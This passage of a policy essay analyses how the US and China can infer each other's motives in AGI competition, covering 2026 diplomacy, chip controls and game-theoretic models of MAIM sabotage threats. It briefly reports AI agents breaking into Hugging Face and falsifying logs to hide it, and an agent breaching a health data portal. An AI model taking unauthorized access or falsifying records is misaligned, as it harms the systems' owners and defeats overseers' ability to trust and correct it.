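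Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments concerned about AI might do better to regulate behavior than capabilities. This would mean monitoring what states do with AI, which is also better evidence of their motives than what they own. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, however, that a state could respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

### Stated aims, secrecy and scale

Public declarations are the easiest evidence to collect but among the weakest, because a frightened government and an ambitious one could make the same statements. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation brief, reports that Xi Jinping urged the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. In November 2026, Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States led the world in superintelligence and would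 not let any global regulation restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

Governments also use such language to win arguments at home. On Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a guest named Edelman said that talk of an AI race served to advance certain objectives in both the United States and China, though he thought it was more of a tool in the United States and "more baked into the dynamic in China". An analyst can learn more from a statement if it reveals an aim that safety does not require, such as control over how other countries govern themselves, or if the speaker had a reason to hide it.

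A greedy state may conceal its AGI program so that others do not unite against it too early, but a security seeker may also conceal its program to keep out thieves and saboteurs. The American and Chinese governments both have grounds to worry about such intrusions. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Stokes advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. This is a think tank's advice, not government policy, but Chinese security officials can read it. The more openly one side discusses theft or sabotage, the less it can learn about the other's motives from its secrecy.

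A state's spending on AGI would reveal something about its motives if it far exceeded what security or profit could explain, but nobody knows how much AGI is worth for either purpose. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for the year at $650 billion, and cites a projection that total American spending on computing for AI will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. An analyst who treated the scale of spending as a sign of greed would have to conclude that the United States was greedier than China. An American analyst who explains the American companies' spending by their expectation of profit should accept the same explanation for Chinese companies.

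### Military use and inspection

Military use of AI is weak evidence of greedy motives, because every large army will adopt a technology this broad. The mission matters more. An AI system that protects a country's own networks doesn't threaten other countries, while one that locates another country's missile submarines could help prepare a first strike. An analyst can apply Glaser's distinction between necessary and optional offense by asking whether a state in the rival's position could be safe without the system. The doubts about distinguishability apply here too, since similar software may serve both missions. Analysts would probably learn more from exercises, doctrine and the forces that the software supports than from the software itself.

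Accepting inspection was one of the better signals of a state's motives in the nuclear era. Vaynman and Volpe describe West German officials who worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. The officials also saw that inspections would let the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give them less reason to attack. West Germany could accept inspections because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks, aircraft or the rest of its economy.

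An AGI laboratory may reveal a lot about all of them, so more security seekers will refuse. This table uses invented rates and the same starting estimate of 30 percent to show how much the meaning of a refusal can change.

| Site | Greedy states that refuse | Security seekers that refuse | Estimate after a refusal | Estimate after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
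| AGI laboratories | 95% | 70% | 37% | 7% |

A rival's refusal to open its AGI laboratories does not show that it is greedy, although refusing nuclear inspections may. Agreeing to inspections would be good evidence of security-seeking motives in both cases. Inspections that reveal less might be worth designing, because more security seekers could then agree to them and a refusal would be more informative.

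### Safety, benefits and past conduct

Greedy and security-seeking states both have reason to spend on safety. A state that wants to dominate others with AGI must first control the system, so Hendrycks and colleagues' warning about loss of control applies to it as much as to a peaceful state. The word "safety" can also cover different purposes. Johnson expects Beijing to keep frontier work "safe, reliable, and controllable", which he takes to mean that the Party's priorities for internal security and political-military integration will shape that work. Research on preventing accidents may share some methods with research on keeping a model politically obedient.

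Safety measures reveal more about a state's motives if they protect a rival and require the state to give something up. For example, a government that used an AI system to find a flaw in a rival's power grid, and reported the flaw instead of saving it for a war, would give up an advantage that a greedy state would want to keep.

A state may share the benefits of AI out of generosity or to make others dependent on it. Johnson reports that Alibaba plans to make its Tongyi Qianwen model an open "Android for the AI era", and he sees the company's plans for a global network as part of a Chinese effort to gain power abroad. Users can keep a model they have downloaded, but the owner of an online service can cut them off. Giving models away therefore gives a state less leverage than selling access to them, so it is somewhat better evidence of modest aims.

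That evidence may soon disappear. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, predicts that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Chinese companies may want to charge for their best products, and their government may fear that dangerous models will reach criminals or foreign armies, so the change alone would not show a turn toward aggression. Anthropic, an American AI company, withheld its Mythos model from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it, according to TAG24. Analysts who accept that reason should also consider it when a Chinese company withholds a model.

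Past conduct abroad avoids the ambiguity of the technology and is hard to fake, but it can still mislead. China's intervention in Korea was defensive in Van Evera's account, and a Chinese analyst has to decide whether the American invasion of Iraq was expansion by a strong state or a blunder caused partly by mistaken intelligence. The best cases for judging motive are those in which a state expanded although it faced no serious threat. Several such cases under different governments are stronger evidence than anything an analyst is likely to learn from a data center. Even these cases may not predict future conduct, because the leaders who control AGI may not share their predecessors' aims.

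### Why a company's aims are poor evidence of a state's

Private companies do much of the work in both countries, and they have their own reasons to talk about a race. The Wire China recounts OpenAI's warning that without access to copyrighted data "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". Companies have used similar arguments to ask for more energy infrastructure and the removal of state regulation. Anthropic has urged American policymakers to tighten controls on chips and on the copying of American models, saying this might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. It also said it supports engaging with Chinese experts on safety. These companies are making requests to the American government, so a Chinese analyst would be wrong to read their statements as American policy.

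Companies, researchers and officials can all influence one another. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American chip controls of October 2022 partly to a few people who had moved between a Georgetown research center and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Senior officials grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release that November. The chip controls could therefore have come partly from fear of catastrophe, fear of China, commercial interest and a desire to dominate, and a foreign observer could not tell these motives apart from the controls alone.

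American analysts risk a similar error about China. Johnson quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal, and treats the remark as a sign of how the Party-state now sees the technology. But Wu's company sells cloud computing, so he has an interest in people believing him. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is better evidence of official intentions, since the city's government and national ministries helped found it in 2020. Chinese companies must align with the Party's plans more closely than American companies must with Washington's, so their aims reveal somewhat more about the state. Even so, a company may adopt official language to win subsidies.

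### What the record shows about China

Analysts disagree about whether China has a national AGI program at all. CNAS applies four interpretive lenses to China's approach and concludes that it is "a messy and still-developing mix of all the lenses". AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud, Stokes writes that China has not made AGI a formal national goal. The country's fifteenth Five-Year Plan refers only to exploring paths toward it. China is also investing heavily in robotics, which some researchers think could lead to more general intelligence by a different route from the American one.

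Johnson argues that AGI has become central to Beijing's strategy. He cites the 2017 national AI plan, which included research on general AI models and theory, and a 2018 Politburo session at which Xi called for breakthroughs at the frontier. Local governments later set up AGI projects. In 2023 the city of Beijing adopted measures that covered shared computing power, training data and new paths toward AGI, and in 2025 Shanghai launched a program with its own list of AGI subfields. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson says that Beijing treats advanced research and the spread of AI through the economy as parts of one strategy, so evidence that it is spreading AI doesn't count against its commitment to advanced research.

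His evidence is strongest for the local programs, which use the Chinese term for AGI, and weaker for the national government. He notes that the 2018 speech did not use the term, and the passages he quotes from the 2025 industrial and "AI+" documents concern large models, intelligent agents and the modernization of industry. He infers from these passages that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a national benchmark, but someone who thought Beijing wanted better factories and public services could cite them too.

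Chan (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee. He said that Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. An essay in American Affairs agrees that Chinese methods and measures of success differ from American ones, but considers Beijing's desire for international leadership in AI "beyond dispute". Experts at a meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also warned against describing the competition as a simple or symmetric race. They preferred to define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating much of research and development. By that standard, China could pursue the capabilities that worry Washington without adopting AGI as a goal.

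Settling this dispute would show what China wants to build, but not what it wants to do with it. If Johnson is right, China might be seeking AGI because it fears an American monopoly. If Chan is right, a greedy China might still see better factories, drones and logistics as a surer way to expand than a speculative breakthrough. An analyst who learned that Beijing had a formal AGI program should therefore change their estimate of China's greed much less than the headlines would suggest.

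Those who think China has revisionist aims, meaning it wants to remake the international order, have to show that it wants more than security. Johnson comes close to doing so. He writes that Beijing sees AGI as a "lever of international power" and that the competition is a contest between political systems, in which success would let the Party influence how intelligent systems are governed and exported. It would be important evidence of revisionist aims if China used its AI exports to demand political concessions it did not need for its own safety. But Johnson mostly cites plans for domestic research and industry, which show that Beijing wants influence but not how it would use it.

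The same sources also use the language of an insecure state. Xi has asked for "autonomous and controllable" hardware and software and for sovereignty over core technologies, which a government that depends on foreign chips would want whatever its other aims. American export controls are an obvious reason for this worry, but they cannot be the only one, because Xi called for self-reliance in his 2018 speech, four years before the broad controls on advanced chips. Neither greed nor insecurity explains the whole record better than the other. The documents Johnson quotes justify confidence that China wants to lead in AI, but much less confidence about why.

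### How the American record looks from abroad

A reader in Beijing can build a similar case from American documents. An article in China-US Focus, an online journal on relations between the two countries, traces an American strategy of "technological leadership in the AGI domain" through orders and plans from Trump's first term, a January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, and a July 2025 package that included a plan titled *Winning the Race*. It describes Stargate, a data-center venture that OpenAI and other companies announced, as a cornerstone of the January order. The title of the first-term order it names refers to artificial intelligence, not AGI. Johnson and the article reach matching conclusions because each reads the other government's general AI plans as steps toward AGI.

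Some of the American evidence is more direct. The Wire China writes that the Biden administration reportedly adopted its chip controls, and a rule that limited access to American technology around the world, partly to secure an AGI lead over China. The early Trump administration seemed more skeptical of AGI, but it still spoke of a race that only one side could win and sought to protect the global position of American AI products. A government would want such a lead whether it feared what China might do with AGI or meant to use the lead to dominate.

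Trump's choice of words adds to the confusion. He and his officials call AI in general "superintelligence" or "SI", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains. When he told the Asia-Pacific leaders that Americans had "just invented SI", he was probably boasting about existing products. But Hendrycks and colleagues use "superintelligence" for technology that would put every other state at its owner's mercy. A Chinese analyst who understood Trump in that sense would conclude that he had announced a successful bid for dominance.

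The United States has also shown restraint, though mostly through its companies. Anthropic gave up some sales by withholding Mythos, and a company that pauses training after an accident gives up time, which may be more valuable. Observers in Beijing can infer from such a pause that the company takes accidents seriously, but not that the American government would refrain from using a model it could control. Companies' voluntary promises to the White House about audits and internal controls have the same limit. The government would provide evidence about its own motives if it accepted a limit on its own use of AI or let foreign observers confirm that a pause had taken place.

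Chip controls matter more to Beijing because they are the state's own act and they hurt China directly. They are not clear evidence of greed, because a security-seeking United States that thought China might be greedy would also want to slow it down. Analysts could learn more from the scope of the controls. Limits on the most advanced chips, which a military rival could use, are easier to explain by fear than limits on equipment for hospitals or farms would be. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump said in November 2026 that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once newer ones had replaced them. The remark fits a government that wants to stay ahead, but it is little evidence of why.

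### What the diplomacy of 2026 revealed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. TAG24 notes that before the meeting they had cooperated little on AI since 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons.

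At their Washington meeting in September, the U.S. and Chinese leaders agreed on what the White House called the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and on a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement, notes that the announcement gave no opening date for the channel. The governments also had not specified which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

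On November 10, Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, but that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) also notes that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

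Six days after Bessent's speech, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips through data centers in other countries, so the new rule requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for their third meeting that year.

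After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese account was less specific. According to Rediff, the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Both governments promised more cooperation on AI, but neither announced a way to check the military commitment.

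Either a greedy or a security-seeking government might sign any of these agreements. A greedy government also wants its leaders, rather than a machine, to decide when to attack, and promising this would not stop it from starting a war. It would also like to learn about a dangerous accident in the other country and about better ways to test its own models. In Kydd's terms, these gestures are small enough for either type to make. The agreements may still be worthwhile because they could prevent a war that neither government wants, but they should hardly change an estimate of motive.

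The chip rule and the talks are also hard to interpret as signals from a single actor. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the departments of Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who both sat beside Trump in Shenzhen, had helped to draft the latest controls. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told the newspaper that officials in Beijing blamed the new measures on divisions within the administration and so had a reason to protect their relationship with Trump. If she is right, they were reasoning as Glaser recommends, by asking which people in the rival government had gained from recent events, rather than treating the controls as proof of a settled American intention.

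The incident channel may produce better evidence if the governments use it. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to handle events such as an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in the other country. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought the channel would last only if the governments could protect sensitive information, which is a version of the disclosure problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

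A government gives up more by reporting its own failures than by agreeing to report them. If it told its rival about an intrusion by its systems before the rival discovered it, it would reveal what those systems could do and perhaps how they did it. A state that planned to use the same methods in an attack would lose more by doing this, so prompt reports would be modest evidence that it had no such plan. A delay would be weaker evidence of such a plan, since governments may not know what their companies' systems have done. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

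A greedy state could also misuse the channel by reporting a deliberate attack as an accident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides possible incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks with AI, but the victim may not be able to tell which has happened. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, but as an American ally it has little reason to suspect that Washington ordered the breach. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, officials in Beijing would have judged an American report of an accident largely by what they already thought of American motives.

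## What would each type do if its AGI program were threatened with sabotage?

If officials in Beijing blamed an intrusion of that kind on an American AGI program, they might threaten to sabotage the program unless Washington halted the work. Washington might make the same threat to Beijing. The threatened state can halt its program, but it has at least six other options. It can negotiate limits on both sides, hide its work, harden it (protect it so that sabotage fails or does less damage), speed up, threaten to retaliate, or strike first.

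| Response | A security-seeking state chooses it if | A greedy state chooses it if |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | It expects the threatener to stop too and leave it alone | Sabotage is nearly certain and a mutual halt is better than losing the program |
| Negotiate limits | It can check that the threatener keeps them | Talks buy time, or the limits would hold the threatener back more |
| Hide | It expects sabotage even if it complies | It wants to finish before rivals can act |
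| Harden | It thinks it needs the program to be safe | Protection costs less than giving up its chance to dominate |
| Speed up | It fears that the threatener will overtake it | A finished system would put it beyond reach |
| Threaten back | It wants to deter an attack | It wants cover for its bid for dominance |
| Strike first | It expects an attack whatever it does | It can remove its main competitor |

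The types differ most over stopping and negotiating, because a security-seeking state can be content with a mutual halt. Their reasons for the other five responses differ, but their conduct would look much the same to an observer.

Both types have an obvious reason to hide their programs, since a rival cannot sabotage what it cannot find. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that it would be rational for China to spread false information understating its progress in order to prevent sabotage. An American government under a Chinese threat would have the same incentive.

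Hardening takes money and time away from research, which makes it harder to speed up. A state that thinks it is close to finishing may hurry and leave its sites exposed, while one that expects a long contest has more reason to harden them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe racing as a willingness to sacrifice some safety for a competitive advantage, so a government of either type that takes loss of control seriously should be reluctant to hurry.

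Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, describe a strategy that combines several of these responses. The United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its AI development and make its progress difficult for a rival to judge. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. One attraction they mention is that a decisive American victory would remain possible. A Chinese analyst would expect a greedy state to want that, but a United States that only wanted to protect its laboratories might take the same three steps.

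### Why stopping has to bring safety

Threats by powerful states fail surprisingly often. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how scholars count. The usual explanation is that the target thought the threat was a bluff or the harm was bearable. Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, adds that a target may fully believe a threat and still defy it because it expects to suffer whether or not it complies.

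Pauly calls the promise to spare a target that complies "coercive assurance". In the assurance dilemma, the steps that make a threat more credible make this promise less credible. Suppose a government openly expands its ability to disable foreign data centers. Its rival becomes more certain that the threat is real, but also sees that the government could still carry it out after the rival complied. Pauly's 2024 article *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* applies this logic to the bargaining over Iran's nuclear program. Governments tend to neglect assurances. In the U.S. National Security Strategy documents published since 1987, Pauly counted about thirteen times as many threats as assurances, on average.

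Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that the credibility of assurances depends on power and a reputation for restraint. A government that sabotaged a rival's laboratories during talks would show that it could carry out a threat, but its next promise of restraint would be less credible.

Even a sincere threatener may struggle to reassure its target if it has attached the same punishment to several demands. The United States and China also disagree about Taiwan and trade, so if Washington threatened sabotage in general terms, leaders in Beijing might expect another dispute to revive the danger after they had halted their AGI program. Pauly recommends "disentangling" demands, so that each has its own punishment and a partial concession brings partial relief. Similarly, chip controls give Beijing no reason to halt its program if Washington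 would keep them whatever Beijing did about AGI.

The government making the threat may also be unable to promise restraint on behalf of everyone who could do harm. At Fort William Henry in 1757, French commanders agreed terms with a surrendering British garrison, but France's Native allies, who felt cheated of their plunder, attacked the retreating column. An agreement between the United States and China would not bind Russia, which Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it cannot otherwise compete. An American president's promise could also be undone by Congress, the next president or the private companies that make many of the key decisions about American AI. China's leaders would have to control their own companies and local governments, although a one-party state may find this easier.

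A concession can make matters worse by revealing information. A state that opened its laboratories to prove it had stopped might show that it had got further than the threatening state thought, and the threatening state might then demand more. Pauly suggests that the threatening state share what it already knows, so that the target can safely admit that much. Intelligence services would dislike this, because a target that learned what they had seen could work out how to hide the rest.

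Getting a state to undo something (compellence) is harder than getting it not to start (deterrence), because the threatener may already be inflicting harm and has to promise to stop. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly classifies the demand that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons as compellence and warns that compellence can undermine deterrence. Similarly, threatening a state that might begin a bid for AI dominance requires less reassurance than demanding that it dismantle an existing program.

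The promise to spare a state that complies does not have to be perfect. Pauly observes that targets accept a bigger risk of being punished anyway if the threatened punishment is severe. In his account, Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003 without much assurance, but the concession was partial and Iran hid the rest of its activities.

### When does each type stop?

Pauly's term covers only the threatened punishment. He treats the fear that a concession will leave a state weaker in later disputes as a separate problem. With AGI, that fear may be the greater one, because a state that stopped while the threatener carried on could end up at the threatener's mercy even without sabotage. A simple example with illustrative numbers can include this fear by counting a halt as safe only if the threatener also holds back.

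| Outcome for the threatened state | Security-seeking | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| It continues and the threatener does nothing | 5 | 9 |
| It continues and the threatener sabotages its program | −4 | −2 |
| It stops and the threatener also holds back | 3 | 1 |
| It stops and the threatener carries on | −6 | −6 |

The greedy state gains more from a successful program and less from a mutual halt. Both types do worst if they stop alone. Let q be the chance of sabotage if the state continues, and r the chance that the threatener also holds back if the state stops. A security-seeking state can expect

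5(1 − q) − 4q = 5 − 9q

if it continues, and

3r − 6(1 − r) = 9r − 6

if it stops. It does at least as well by stopping if 9r − 6 ≥ 5 − 9q, which means that q + r must be at least 1.22. A greedy state can expect 9 − 11q if it continues and 7r − 6 if it stops, so it stops if 11q + 7r is at least 15. The next table gives the smallest chance of sabotage that would persuade each type.

| Chance that the threatener also holds back (r) | Security-seeking state stops if q is at least | Greedy state stops if q is at least |
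|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never stops | Never stops |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | Never stops |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | Never stops |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.73 |

At r = 0, neither type stops, even if sabotage is certain. The security-seeking state would get −4 by continuing and −6 by stopping. A more severe threat could change this, because an attack that harmed the state far beyond the loss of its AGI program might lower its payoff for continuing from −4 to −8. But that threat would be closer to a threat of war.

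The example also shows how the assurance dilemma can make a threat fail. Suppose q is 0.6 and r is 0.7. They add up to 1.3, so a security-seeking state stops. The threatener then demonstrates its ability to sabotage. This makes the threat more believable and raises q to 0.9, but it also frightens the target, and r falls to 0.3. The total is now 1.2, so the state continues.

The two types respond differently to threats and promises. For the security-seeking state in this example, a rise in r has the same effect as an equal rise in q. The greedy state responds more to q, because sabotage leaves it 11 worse off than success, while the threatener's restraint leaves it only 7 better off. Raising q by 0.1 and lowering r by 0.1 would therefore not affect the security-seeking state's choice, but would move the greedy state slightly closer to stopping. The greedy state's stronger response to threats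 agrees with the deterrence model, but firmness alone is not enough, because this greedy state never stops if r is below 0.57, however high q is.

### How a threat can destroy evidence

A threat of sabotage can reveal a state's motive. If q is 0.6 and r is 0.75, a security-seeking state stops and a greedy one continues, so an observer can tell them apart. If r is instead 0.25, both continue, and the observer learns nothing about their motives.

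Either type could also harden its program. Suppose hardening subtracts 1 from the state's payoff and cuts the chance of sabotage from 0.9 to 0.4. The table gives each response's value to each type, first when the state has little confidence that the threatener would hold back and then when it has a lot.

| Response | Security-seeking, r = 0.5 | Greedy, r = 0.5 | Security-seeking, r = 0.9 | Greedy, r = 0.9 |
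|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | −1.5 | −2.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Continue without hardening | −3.1 | −0.9 | −3.1 | −0.9 |
| Continue and harden | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

Both types harden their programs when r is 0.5, but only the greedy state does when r is 0.9. Hardening is therefore good evidence of greed only if the target had a believable alternative.

Secrecy loses value as evidence in the same way. Suppose that without a threat, 60 percent of greedy states and 20 percent of security seekers would hide their programs. Discovering a hidden program would then raise the estimated probability that a state is greedy from 30 to 56 percent. If a threat led 95 percent of greedy states and 85 percent of security seekers to hide theirs, the same discovery would raise the estimate only to 32 percent. A government that makes a threat and then interprets secrecy as it did before will become much too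 suspicious.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) risks this error in its defense of MAIM. It argues that if a rival hardens its AI development and rejects demands for transparency and negotiation, despite intermediate steps of escalation, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival’s belligerent intentions". This is a more careful test than hardening alone, because refusing to negotiate is also evidence. But a frightened state may also refuse if it expects inspectors to find targets for saboteurs or its rival to ignore any agreement. The test therefore works only after the threatening state has offered a halt that a frightened state could believe in.

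American analysts also recommend hardening for reasons unrelated to conquest. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict without disrupting American technological progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, offers restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If Washington took this advice and declined to open its laboratories, a Chinese analyst who applied Hendrycks and Khoja's test would count the United States as belligerent. An American who finds that conclusion absurd should be equally cautious about inferring belligerence from Chinese hardening.

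### Which type does MAIM presuppose?

The states that Hendrycks and colleagues describe compete mainly out of fear, so most would presumably accept a mutual halt if they could count on one. But a state that ignores repeated warnings and still bids for dominance sounds greedy, and Hendrycks and Khoja treat it that way. They call the pursuit of total dominance coercive and the threat of sabotage self-defense. MAIM therefore relies on security-seeking motives to explain why states would comply and on greedy motives to justify sabotaging those that don't. This account leaves out a state that continues because it doesn't believe the promise attached to the threat.

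In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) instead call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Two security-seeking governments could easily disagree in the same way and so begin a spiral.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption that does not depend on retaliation or on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. But an anonymous saboteur cannot promise much, because a target that does not know who attacked it does not know whom to satisfy. Wildeford and Delaney also note that a state can rebuild its data centers or train its models elsewhere. If the threatener has to keep sabotaging the program, it is fighting a campaign rather than deterring a rival.

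Distrust could also make threats ineffective. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, and that Russia, for example, would take no comfort in American assurances of peaceful use. By the same reasoning, a state that stopped its own program under threat could not trust its rival to do the same. In the example above, no threat would work if r were close to zero.

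MAIM's supporters can answer that r need not depend on trust. Under a mutual threat, a state that stops its program keeps its means of sabotage and can use them if the other side carries on. Suppose the threatener would hold back willingly with a probability of 0.2, and that the state that stopped could otherwise disable the threatener's program 70 percent of the time. The chance that both programs end up halted is

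0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76

A security-seeking state would then stop if q were at least 0.46, and a greedy one if q were at least 0.88. The figure is generous because disabling the threatening state's program could start a war. But mutual vulnerability provides some of the assurance that a one-sided threat lacks.

This answer requires both programs to stay exposed. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if states can see each other's projects well and disrupt them easily. They thought both conditions probably held in 2025, when training a frontier model took many thousands of advanced chips, but might not last. Each program's security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to breach. Delaney suggests that someone who preferred MAIM to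 an American race would avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. Few governments of either type would readily accept that, and a greedy state could gain a lot by secretly hardening its program while its rivals left theirs exposed.

MAIM's promoters may also have made its promise less believable. The pro-MAIM TIME essay *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes the framework as "designed to maintain strategic advantage" and to restrict rivals' ambitions. A Chinese official who read this would have reason to doubt that Washington would accept a halt that left the two countries equal.

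### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman and colleagues argue that even a credible threat might fail, because stopping is about as bad for the state as being attacked, since it loses its program either way. This is close to the case in which r is zero, where the state has no reason to comply. It is also why assurance matters so much here. A robbery victim who hands over a wallet keeps their life, but a state that gives up its AGI program to avoid sabotage keeps only what the threatener allows.

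Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that intends to build superintelligence no matter what. Hardening would use up some of the rival's resources, and a threat aimed at the most dangerous methods could push it toward safer ones. Their main example of a dangerous method is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers.

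A narrower demand does make the threat more effective in the example. Suppose the state can keep its program if it gives up fully automated research. It gets 4 if the threatener gives this up too, and −2 if the threatener does not, since it would be behind but still in the contest. A security-seeking state can then expect 6r − 2 by complying, and it does so if

9q + 6r ≥ 7

Even if r is zero, a security-seeking state complies if the chance of sabotage, q, is at least 0.78. Suppose a greedy state values the first outcome at 3 and the second at −2. It complies if 11q + 5r is at least 11, so if r is zero it complies only if sabotage is certain. Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore right that MAIM does not need to stop AI development altogether, and their reply is most persuasive when the threat leaves the target with a program worth keeping.

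But the threatener must then be able to tell permitted research from forbidden research. Arnold doubts that it could. He expects states to watch chips and data centers, although new algorithms may matter as much. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025 by needing much less computing than comparable American models. A government might also mistake China's stockpiling of chips for a national cloud service for a bid to build superintelligence.

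False alarms weaken a threat because states that comply may be sabotaged anyway. Suppose r is 0.5 and the threatener never makes a mistake. A security-seeking state then accepts the narrower demand if q is at least 0.44. If the threatener wrongly sabotages 30 percent of the states that comply, costing them their programs, q has to be at least 0.61. Missed violations also weaken the threat, since they lower q and encourage both types to continue in secret.

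Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM offers inspections to reduce the problem. They are right about the breakthroughs, but poor visibility results partly from the threat of sabotage, which gives states more reason to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Arnold thinks it might take days or less. If he is right, inspections would probably come too late, and a frightened state might act on its first suspicion.

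The two sides also disagree about how precise the threat has to be. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a rival could advance in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ambiguous threats can deter. They point out that the United States has not said exactly what would bring retaliation, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down its power grid. Ambiguity probably does discourage a greedy state from testing the limits, but it works less well on a security-seeking state, which needs to know how to comply. If such a state cannot tell whether its ordinary research might provoke an attack, it has a reason to hide all of it. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend ongoing talks to clarify the limits, which would help if the talks came before the first attack.

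Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that the threatening state may not dare to carry out its threat, because the target can threaten to retaliate. They point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders knew this, q would be low and neither type would stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states could begin with limited sabotage and show their resolve by escalating gradually. Threats of limited sabotage are easier to believe, but limited sabotage does less damage and shows the target which weaknesses to repair.

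Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as the threatener:

- He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence.
- If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would respond with sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months.
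- If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

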